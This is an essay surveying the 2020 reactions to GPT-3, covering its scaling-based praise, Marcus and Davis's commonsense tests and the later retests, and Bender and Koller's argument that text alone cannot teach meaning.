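# Reactions to GPT-3 in 2020: Marcus and Davis, Bender and Koller, and the Guardian op-ed

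## GPT-3 and the public reaction to it in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer system that predicts text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in a research paper in May 2020 and began letting selected outsiders try it in June. Given a few opening words, GPT-3 could continue for several paragraphs in the same style, and readers often had trouble telling the result from a person's writing. With the right opening, it could also produce poems, trivia answers and short pieces of working computer code. By the end of July, newspapers were covering it, and engineers, columnists and philosophers were arguing over what it could do and whether it understood anything.

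### How GPT-3 produced text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 computed a probability for each token that could come next, based on the text so far. A program picked one, added it to the end and ran the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a short essay. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation.

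Training used the same task on existing text. The model computed a probability for each possible next token, and the training program adjusted the model's parameters (the numbers that determine those probabilities) to make the actual next token more likely. The score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The loss does not depend on whether a sentence is true, except to the extent that true sentences are more common in the training text.

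GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and reported training it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team had filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Another 22% came from a more selective collection of web pages, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia (the figures are rounded). The team also tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, a problem known as contamination. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the team checked how contamination affected the results and found the effect minimal on most tests.

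Users could set GPT-3's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the program chooses between them with those probabilities. At 0.5, the probability of "dog" rises to about 0.94, and at 2 it falls to about 0.67. At 0, the program always chooses "dog". In *Doctor GPT-3*, an October 2020 test for the medical technology firm Nabla, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire got two opposite answers from the same prompt at a temperature of 0.9. At 0, a similar prompt always produced the same answer. A single continuation posted online, if generated at a high temperature, is therefore only one of many that the same prompt could have produced.

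OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to follow instructions or answer questions. The model did these things only when the prompt made a suitable response the likely next text. In July, the software engineer Kevin Lacker tested it for *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, using a prompt laid out as a series of questions and answers. He asked how many eyes a giraffe has, and GPT-3 answered that it has two. The layout mattered because a question on its own can just as well be followed by another question, as on an exam paper.

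Brown and colleagues' main finding concerned few-shot learning, in which a model does a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Researchers had usually fine-tuned a model for each task, training it further on thousands of labelled examples. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage. The prompt demonstrated the format with "Alice went to visit her friend ____ → Bob". A later item, about George buying a ball, a glove and a blank, stopped at the arrow, where the natural continuation is "bat".

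GPT-3 got 76.2% of the LAMBADA passages right with no examples, above the previous best of 68.0%. Its score fell to 72.5% with one example and rose to 86.4% with several. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model may need several examples before it can pick up the pattern. They left open whether it learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one that was already in its training text.

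GPT-3's results on other tests were more uneven. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt, while a much smaller fine-tuned model had scored 36.6%. GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### From the May paper to the October criticism

Few people outside the field noticed the paper. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced a private test version with a "text in, text out" interface, where users sent a prompt over the internet and got back a continuation. OpenAI kept the model on its own machines, partly to earn money from it and partly to be able to cut off anyone who misused it. People had to apply for access, so most of the public knew GPT-3 only from what successful applicants chose to post.

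Users posted a great deal about GPT-3 in July 2020. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist, wrote on Twitter that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future", and linked to songs, press releases and technical manuals he had made with it. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and it produced a passable story about Twitter in Jerome's style. Sharif Shameem, a web developer, showed it writing the code for a button when asked for one that looks like a watermelon.

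Will Douglas Heaven collected these examples in MIT Technology Review on 20 July, under the headline *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which summed up the mood of much of the later coverage. Heaven credited the results to excellent engineering and compared GPT-3 to a vast scrapbook that glued together snippets of text from the internet. Heaven thought its glaring mistakes showed a total lack of common sense. The scrapbook comparison was conjecture, since Heaven acknowledged in the same passage that nobody was clear about what went on inside the model.

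Heaven also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written on Twitter that the "GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the system "still has serious weaknesses and sometimes makes very silly mistakes". Altman still called GPT-3 an early glimpse of a technology that would change the world.

On 18 July Willison (2020) passed on an estimate by Max Woolf, who had used GPT-3 to write comic tweets. Woolf estimated that 30% to 40% were usable, up from 5% to 10% with GPT-2. Most of the output still had to be thrown away, which Woolf thought ruled GPT-3 out for a commercial product. Readers of the tweets that people shared could not see the discarded output. In *GPT-3: What's it good for?*, a survey of the year for an academic journal, Robert Dale (2020) judged that many of the impressive demonstrations came from running the same prompt a few times and keeping the best result.

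The general press began covering GPT-3 in the last week of July. On July 29, the New York Times ran an opinion column by Farhad Manjoo, which Gulf News reprinted as *Artificial intelligence*. Manjoo had never expected a computer to write a newspaper column and now thought "the day is nigh". Manjoo called the software "amazing, spooky, humbling and more than a little terrifying", and worried about a flood of text that nobody could tell from human writing. The column also quoted the blogger Janelle Shane, who had given GPT-3 three sentences about whales. She could tell that the sentences GPT-3 added were original because almost all of them were wrong.

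Reactions then became more critical. In August MIT Technology Review published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in which the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the system's grasp of the everyday world. In September the Guardian printed an op-ed under GPT-3's name and drew complaints about how it had done so. On 27 October Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote, citing the Nabla test as evidence, that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of large language models, a remark Robitzki reported in *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3*.

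Riera and colleagues tested GPT-3 on medical tasks, starting with the least dangerous. As a receptionist, it offered a patient a 7pm appointment although the patient had set a 6pm limit. Given a four-page table of insurance benefits, it found the patient's charge for an X-ray ($10) but could not add it to the charge for other examinations. In one diagnosis, it ignored a girl's fever and mentioned a rash she did not have. It missed a blood clot in the lung in another. In a mock counselling session, it told a patient that suicide was a good idea.

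These are serious failures, but Riera and colleagues published single exchanges and no counts, so the exchanges show that such errors happen but not how often. OpenAI's guidelines already listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. The test and LeCun's post were also not independent, because two of LeCun's former colleagues had helped found Nabla and LeCun had read drafts of the write-up.

LeCun's wider claim was that scaling up language models would not produce intelligent machines. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quotes his post comparing the approach to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". The planes may set altitude records, but reaching the moon requires a different kind of vehicle. A test of one model at one size cannot establish this claim, because it depends on what happens as models grow. Enthusiasts had their own argument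 about the effects of scale.

### The case from scaling

The fullest version of the favorable reaction to GPT-3 is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in 2020 and has revised since. Branwen was impressed by how little was new in GPT-3. The design dated from 2018, the training task was predicting the next token, and the data was ordinary web text. OpenAI had mostly made everything bigger. Yet GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a prompt, an ability that GPT-2 barely had and that nobody had built in. Branwen took this to be a difference in kind, and inferred that abilities researchers had been trying to design by hand might appear on their own in a large enough model.

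Branwen argues that a model trained to predict text learns more than style because the easy gains run out. It first picks up the frequencies of letters, then spelling, then which words go together. The remaining errors are ones such as ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a character who is dead and then alive ten sentences later. Each adds almost nothing to the average loss, so a small drop in loss late in training can reflect a large improvement in how much sense the text makes. Arithmetic works in a similar way on this account. A model can memorise some sums, but the internet contains too many to memorise, and at some point the most compact way to predict them all is to do addition.

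Branwen admits to having found this argument too neat for years, "too much like a magic trick". It shows that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, and leaves open whether any model one could afford would get near that. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because of a measurement. Across models of very different sizes, Brown and colleagues found that the loss fell along a smooth curve,

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

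where C is the computation used in training, in units of a petaflop/s-day (a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much, the formula gives 1.24. Put as probabilities, the typical figure for the right token would rise from about 18% to about 29%. Many had expected the returns to have flattened before GPT-3's size, Branwen among them, and they had not. Training had cost perhaps $5 million, so there was plenty of room to go on.

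Others shared this reading. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a research workshop on GPT-3 also found it remarkable that its abilities had come from scale alone, and that several expected further improvement from still larger models. The argument is weakest in moving from loss to ability. The curve can be used to predict a model's loss, but not which skills a model would have at a loss of 1.24. Branwen raises that question in the essay and answers, "I don't know."

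That gap itself alarmed some readers, because if abilities appear unplanned, nobody can predict which model will be the first to have a dangerous one. Branwen added that AI researchers had failed to foresee GPT-3 and would make the same soothing public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis were true, so their reassurances carried no information. In a late July post, *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, warned that the means to build something far more powerful already existed and that GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger at Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

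That did not happen on schedule. Nine months later, in the comments under *Are we in an AI overhang*, Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and said events had fallen well short of those fears. Jones still thought the money and machines were available, but had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the budgets.

### What philosophers made of it

On 30 July the philosophy website Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, nine short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, was the most impressed, and saw "hints of general intelligence" in GPT-3. His example was a letter puzzle: if abc goes to abd, what does iijjkk go to? A program written specially for such puzzles had taken years to build. GPT-3 had no training for them and did less well overall, but it gave reasonable answers such as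 iijjll. Heaven had used the word "mindless" as a dismissal, but Chalmers thought mindless training on the statistics of language might turn out to be a path to general intelligence. He was much more doubtful about whether GPT-3 had any understanding, because it never connects its words to perception or action.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who worked at OpenAI, pointed out that GPT-3 had no settled beliefs. It would praise science if the prompt began with Sarah, who likes science, and criticize it if the prompt began with Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Askell did not think anyone could say whether the model understood language without first defining understanding more precisely.

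Carlos Montemayor of San Francisco State University argued that people use language to direct each other's attention to things in a shared world, and that they do so as creatures with needs. On that view, GPT-3's output looks like language but lacks what makes communication possible, and better prediction alone would not provide it.

### Three questions in one argument

Much of the 2020 debate over GPT-3 confused evidence about whether its output was reliable with evidence about whether it grasped meaning. Marcus and Davis disputed its reliability, which can be tested by setting it problems and counting the errors. But a calculator is reliable without understanding anything, and people who understand each other still make mistakes. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two linguists, asked in a much-discussed paper that July whether a system could learn meaning from text alone. A low error rate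 would not by itself have answered their question.

Another question is whether the public was told accurately what it was reading, including who had chosen each sample and how many others they had discarded. This question applies to the tweets of July 2020, to a blog on which the student Liam Porr passed off GPT-3's text as a person's, and to the Guardian's op-ed. It would arise even if everything GPT-3 wrote had been true.

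## Marcus and Davis: fluent text without reliable common sense

Marcus and Davis agreed that GPT-3 wrote good English. But in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published on 22 August 2020, they complained that it often badly misunderstood the world, "which means you can never really trust what it says". They blamed the way it learned, arguing that a language model learns how people use words in relation to other words but nothing about the things those words refer to. GPT-3 could find the words that tend to appear near "grape juice" without ever inferring that grape juice is a drink. They argued that more data would make its text more fluent but no more trustworthy.

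Marcus and Davis could not run GPT-3 themselves. OpenAI had given many journalists access but put the two researchers off indefinitely, which they called "a serious breach of scientific ethics". Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had promised them an invitation with special priority but never followed up. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran the prompts for them. They did not want to ask too much of him, so they tested fewer examples than they would have liked.

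### Grape juice, a dining table and lemonade

In one prompt, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The person has a cold and can't smell the drink, but is thirsty and drinks it anyway. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis thought it wrote this because similar phrases often follow sentences like those in the prompt.

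Marcus and Davis's other runs fit that explanation. They published every result in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, including those for the same story with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant in place of the grape juice. At a temperature of 0, the drinker ended up in hospital each time, and they graded all three answers as successes. The ingredient seems to have made little difference, so whatever led GPT-3 to the wrong answer about grape juice may also have produced its correct answer about bleach.

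In another prompt, a dining table is wider than the doorway it has to go through. GPT-3 suggested removing the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. Most people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off. A table saw is built into a work table, so it can't cut a door that is still standing, and the bottom half of the door would still block the doorway.

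In the lemonade prompt, a party guest stirs a drink with a cigarette, and the text ends with "turned out to be a bad idea because". GPT-3 wrote that it kept falling on the floor, and then that "he" decided to start the Cremation Association of North America, which now has 145 locations.

Summers-Stay had run almost every prompt twice, once at a temperature of 0 and once at 0.7 with some other settings he preferred. The table saw answer came from the run at 0. At 0.7, GPT-3 wrote that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis graded a success. For the lemonade prompt, the cremation answer came at 0.7. At 0, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also graded a success. The article linked to the full list but printed only the failures. Of the other four failures it printed, three came from prompts that failed at both settings, and one came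 from a prompt that Summers-Stay had run only once.

### The full list of 157 runs

The list covers 157 runs of about 80 prompts, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They then dropped the prompts it answered reasonably, without recording how many, so the totals can't be used to calculate an error rate. The list does show what kinds of mistake GPT-3 made. That is almost enough to support the article's claim that GPT-3 was unreliable, because a system that sometimes recommends sawing a door in half needs checking.

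GPT-3's admirers also selected their examples. One user explained in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* that AI Dungeon did not save discarded attempts, so even a complete transcript showed readers only the impressive version. Marcus and Davis at least published all the runs they had kept.

Some of the successes are hard to reconcile with the article's claim that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". One long prompt gives directions to a bridge and warns that if you reach Gloucester, the town with the huge stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. The walker gets distracted, looks up and sees a granite building with a Masonic sign. GPT-3 continued the text by saying that you are in Gloucester and have gone too far. To write that, it had to connect the sign with a detail from much earlier in the prompt.

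In another run, GPT-3 generated the conclusion that a photograph showing both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, born in 1928, was fake. Marcus and Davis warned against assuming that it had compared the dates. Their caution was sensible, but they applied it less to wrong answers, which are no better evidence of what happened inside the model.

### The dispute over prompts

Many readers thought the prompts were unfair. GPT-3 continued texts, and several of the prompts read like the opening of a story. The juice prompt emphasizes the drinker's cold, which would matter only if something were wrong with the drink. In another prompt, a lawyer with stained trousers notices that a stylish bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 had the lawyer wear it to court, which is what would happen next in a comic story. Sabeti had made the general point in July, writing that a failure "only proves that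 your prompt didn't work". Branwen argued similarly that samples of a model's text can prove that the model has some piece of knowledge, but not that it lacks it.

Marcus and Davis had expected this objection. In one version of the grape juice problem in their article, they first explain that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, then end with a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". GPT-3 chose "safe". But they replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

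That is a strong reply for anyone relying on GPT-3, because a person who rewords a question until the answer comes out right must already know the answer. The difference in wording can also be invisible. One prompt on their list, about releasing 38 of 60 potential jurors, produced nonsense because it ended with an extra space. Without the space, GPT-3 correctly gave 22. The reply gives much weaker support to the article's stronger claim, that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. If a change of wording reliably brings out right answers, the model must contain something that produces them.

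If critics can blame every failure on the prompt, no result can ever count against the model. The multiple-choice success is also weak evidence, since a guess between two options is right half the time. The article doesn't include a version of that prompt with bleach, which would have shown whether GPT-3 could tell a dangerous mixture from a safe one. In a fairer test, researchers would settle the wording on practice problems and then use it unchanged on new ones. Critics could then no longer blame failures on a bad prompt, and no one could keep adjusting the wording until the model succeeded.

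### The retests of 2022 and 2023

The blogger Scott Alexander tried the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, described a cycle in which a company releases an AI system, somebody (usually Marcus) finds simple tasks it fails, and a bigger system does those tasks a year or two later. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the new model got five to seven right, depending on how strictly they were marked. It scored 4.5 out of six on the article's failures. In its new answers, the legs came off the table and the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. Alexander gave half a mark for the bathing suit, because the answer acknowledged that it was not normal court attire but suggested the court might be lenient. He accepted that Marcus could still be right about what such models lack, but thought none of these examples showed it.

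Davis and Marcus (2022) responded within days in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, running 80 prompts, nearly the whole set, through the newer model. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. They found some decline themselves. For example, GPT-3 had correctly answered in 2020 that if there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join, there are then seven, but the newer version answered five.

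The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which they called a slight improvement. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 157 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 80) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points, so a rise of 5 points could easily be luck. The formula treats the runs as independent, which they are not, because most prompts appear twice in the 2020 list and again in 2022.

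The 2020 figure also combines two settings, while the 2022 test used only a temperature of 0.7. Separating the grades in the 2020 list by setting changes the comparison a good deal:

| Test | Runs | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 82 | 48 (59%) | 29 | 5 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 75 | 23 (31%) | 41 | 11 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 | 8 |

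The success rate was 19 points higher than in the 2020 runs at the same temperature, 0.7, with a standard error of about 8 points, but about 9 points lower than in the 2020 runs at temperature 0. The small overall rise is an average of these two results. Even the runs at 0.7 are not an exact match, because Summers-Stay had changed other settings too.

The grading may also have hidden some improvement. In one prompt, Tessa is on her way to adopt a dog when she meets Grace, who is giving hers away because Katie is allergic to it. In 2020 Tessa did not ask for the dog at either setting, and Marcus and Davis counted both answers as flawed. In 2022 she asked for it and took it home, as they had wanted. But GPT-3 then added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since, and Marcus and Davis marked the whole answer a failure. The newer model's longer answers gave it more chances to go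 wrong.

The choice of prompts had the opposite effect. Marcus and Davis had kept these prompts partly because a version of GPT-3 failed them in AI Dungeon, so almost any other model would tend to do better on them. Their objection to Alexander's method therefore also applies, less strongly, to their own comparison.

Marcus acknowledged that the models were now more likely to get any given example right, but saw "zero qualitative change". They still lacked what he called cognitive models of the world, meaning an internal account of objects, people and causes that they could reason with. He offered Alexander a bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He wrote that if large language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the world, "I can retire." Alexander declined the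 bet because he also expected them to find failures.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A user soon gave it the 15 prompts from Alexander's post, and it answered all of them correctly. The user had first told it to complete each prompt briefly, which made the task clearer than it had been for GPT-3.

### Whether OpenAI had patched the answers

By 2023 these prompts had been on the web for more than two years, along with explanations of what GPT-3 had got wrong, so a model could have seen the right answers in training. Marcus had raised this possibility in 2022, noting that OpenAI kept its training data secret. Alexander had tried to rule it out for the GPT-2 examples by pairing each one with a similar prompt of his own, and found no sign that anyone had added the answers by hand. The user who tested GPT-4 also reworded a couple of prompts and got equally good results. These checks are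 evidence against simple memorisation, but they were few and informal.

In March 2022, Gary Smith, another critic of the technology, made the stronger accusation that contractors were rewriting GPT-3's answers. The model had given him silly or evasive answers to some questions, then sensible answers to the same questions a day later. OpenAI denied the accusation, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. Chance variation between runs could explain much of what he saw.

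However, OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank example answers, which it used to train GPT-3 further into a version called InstructGPT. Alexander, Davis and Marcus tested this kind of model in 2022. It had learned from people what a helpful answer looks like, which may be why it wandered off the subject less. The 2022 results are therefore poor evidence for the claim in Alexander's subtitle that size alone solves such mistakes.

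### Marcus's position since then

Around the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis, in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, agreed that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes GPT-3 had made, but thought they still lacked a robust understanding of the world. They argued that any one example can be fixed, but new ones keep appearing. In one of their new examples, a recent OpenAI model gave an answer implying that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, a mistake GPT-3 had also made in 2020 and 2022. They also cited failures by AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. One agent needed to ask a particular colleague a question, could not find that person on the office chat system, and gave another user that person's name.

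In October 2026 OpenAI published work by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open question about how closely computers can approximate answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expected mathematicians who understood the papers' "clever new ideas" to use them for all sorts of new work.

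This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 article's description of a language model as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting". A system limited to rearranging familiar text could not have solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians had left open. Marcus responded in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and computer-generated training data. OpenAI had released too little about its method for anyone to tell which. His 2022 claim made an exception for language models combined with symbolic systems, which, like Lean, work by explicit rules. It therefore matters to his case whether Lean helped find the proofs or only checked them afterwards.

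Mathematics also avoids the problem Marcus and Davis started with. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs it published, but a reader with a Lean proof does not have to trust the model. Nobody can check advice about drinks or furniture with a Lean proof. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to keep improving quickly, wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. That fits Marcus's worry about generality, although the gap can widen while performance on both improves.

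In November, Marcus (2026) still held in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models were unreliable and poor at following instructions. The error he admitted was that he had greatly underestimated how long AI companies would keep their high valuations. His main evidence on reliability was studies in which companies saw little return on their spending on AI. Returns also depend on prices and on how firms use the tools, so these studies are weak evidence about whether a model knows that grape juice is safe to drink.

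### What would settle it

Each time a new model corrected the published mistakes, Alexander saw a reason to expect that the next ones would be corrected too, while Marcus saw the new mistakes as a sign that the underlying fault remained. The corrections alone don't establish either conclusion, because a model might pass the old prompts by having learned how liquids and doorways work or by having learned the prompts themselves.

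Marcus's proposed bet could not have distinguished between these explanations because it set no limit on how many prompts he and Davis could try. Given a whole day, a determined tester could find many failures in almost any system or person. Alexander's forecast that same month came closer. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. He had also tried the questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%.

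A decisive test would need both sides to agree beforehand on the kinds of problem, the wording, the grading and the pass mark. Somebody outside the AI companies would write new problems after the model's training had ended, run each several times in several wordings, give the same problems to adults, and count every result. If the model passed the published prompts but failed the new ones, the fixes had only patched the published prompts. If it matched the adults on both, and rewording affected its answers no more than theirs, Marcus and Davis's charge of unreliability would no longer hold for that model on those kinds of problem.

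## Bender and Koller: why text alone might not teach meaning

Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University asked whether a system trained only on text can learn what words mean, whereas Marcus and Davis asked whether people could trust GPT-3's answers. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (Bender and Koller, 2020) discusses GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier Google model that learned by filling in missing words, but it doesn't discuss GPT-3. Bender and Koller presented the paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in early July 2020, just as GPT-3 demonstrations were spreading, and people read it as a verdict on the new model. The paper won the conference's award for best theme paper.

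Readers reasonably took Bender and Koller's argument to apply to GPT-3. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text, which describes the GPT-3 of 2020. They also argue that the amount of text makes no difference, so their argument covers GPT-3 despite its size.

### Form, intent and standing meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth and hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a change in a room. Intents can also concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds. Meaning is then a relation,

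M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding means recovering i from e.

The same expression can convey different intents, so they add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays constant across its uses. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture at her university, Bender (2026) illustrated the difference with a short conversation. One person wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other says yes. The first says, "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," and the second replies, "I didn't say that." The standing meaning of the answer was only that it was raining. The listener inferred the advice about the umbrella from the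 situation and a guess about the speaker.

Standing meanings also need a connection to the world, called grounding, for instance so that someone can check whether a sentence is true. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the grounding problem in 1990 with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

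The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out what the expressions are related to.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

Bender and Koller add a prediction about behaviour, with its own premise:

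5. People constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so a system without meaning would have to memorise endless replies to keep up.
6. Therefore a sensitive enough test would expose it, even if the test used only text.

### The octopus and the Java program

In their best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

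Most of the messages are small talk, and Bender and Koller accept that O could probably keep that up, because small talk is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Fluent chat is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But it has noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered messages about nails with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A has supplied the meaning herself, by assuming the reply came from a person with something to convey.

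Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think O must fail here, because useful advice requires connecting words to real objects. A would discover the deception if she survived the bear.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and one continuation included advice to strap the sticks to your chest and run away. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

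The bear problem also calls for reasoning and creativity, so Bender and Koller devised a narrower test using the programming language Java. Someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without a compiler or any record of what the programs do. The model must then run a new program and give its output. The meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs, and they argue that a learner can't work out how to compute that function from the code alone. In a parallel test, a model gets English text and many unlabelled photos, with nothing connecting the two, and must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and made them unfair on purpose, to show what is missing from the training data.

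Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned new words from someone attending to the same object but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a machine that trains on hundreds of billions of words and may not need to learn the same way.

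### Two claims that can come apart

Bender and Koller claim that form alone does not determine what words refer to, and predict that a system trained on form will eventually fail in a way that reveals its lack of understanding. The conceptual claim could be true even if the prediction is false. After enough years of messages, O might know that coconuts are heavy, that ropes stretch and how catapults go wrong, and give A excellent advice, but still not recognise a coconut that sank to the seabed.

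The prediction is less well supported, because a system without understanding does not have to rely on memorised replies. A calculator can add numbers that nobody has stored in it, and O might likewise combine learned patterns to produce replies it has never seen.

Bender and Koller's claim is also hard to test. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, pointed out that they claim only that there is some test the system would fail, so passing any particular test can't refute them. Michael read the octopus story as an illustration of what O's training lacks, and thought critics who argued over what O might say to A had missed the point.

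Branwen had tried the paper's prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some prompt engineering, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael was unimpressed by the advice, because it required that engineering and because GPT-3's training data almost certainly included similar wildlife advice. The arithmetic is harder to dismiss, because GPT-3 was a pure language model and Bender and Koller had said no such model could do it.

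### What Bender and Koller conceded

Code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the expected output. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably learn what Java means from these tests. But they call this partial grounding, and say the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests.

They make a similar concession about labelled data. In some datasets, people have marked how one text relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first. These labels go beyond form, so a model trained on them might learn some aspects of meaning.

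The third concession concerns translation. Researchers had trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on paired sentences, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They offer another explanation, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But the more text tasks a system can do without understanding, the less reason there is to expect a text conversation to reveal that it doesn't understand.

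The concession about unit tests may damage the argument most. Ordinary web pages contain similar material, such as quizzes with answers, worked sums and long posts with one-line summaries. If this material counts as grounding, GPT-3 had some grounding too, and the argument applies to hardly any real model. If it counts as form, form contains more information about meaning than premise 3 implies.

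### Whether meaning needs the outside world

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject premise 1. They argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its conceptual role, meaning its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent as one. Something is a stamp roughly because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model can learn from text how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, O knows part of the meaning of "coconut" but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Similarly, people knew only part of the meaning of "water" before they learned it was H₂O.

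Piantadosi and Hill also point out that people understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. This is a good objection to the theory that meaning is reference, but Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent and allow for intents about imaginary worlds. Piantadosi and Hill address intent separately. They argue that language models have structured internal states that cause their output, and think the models probably do some implicit planning. They offer less evidence for planning than for conceptual roles.

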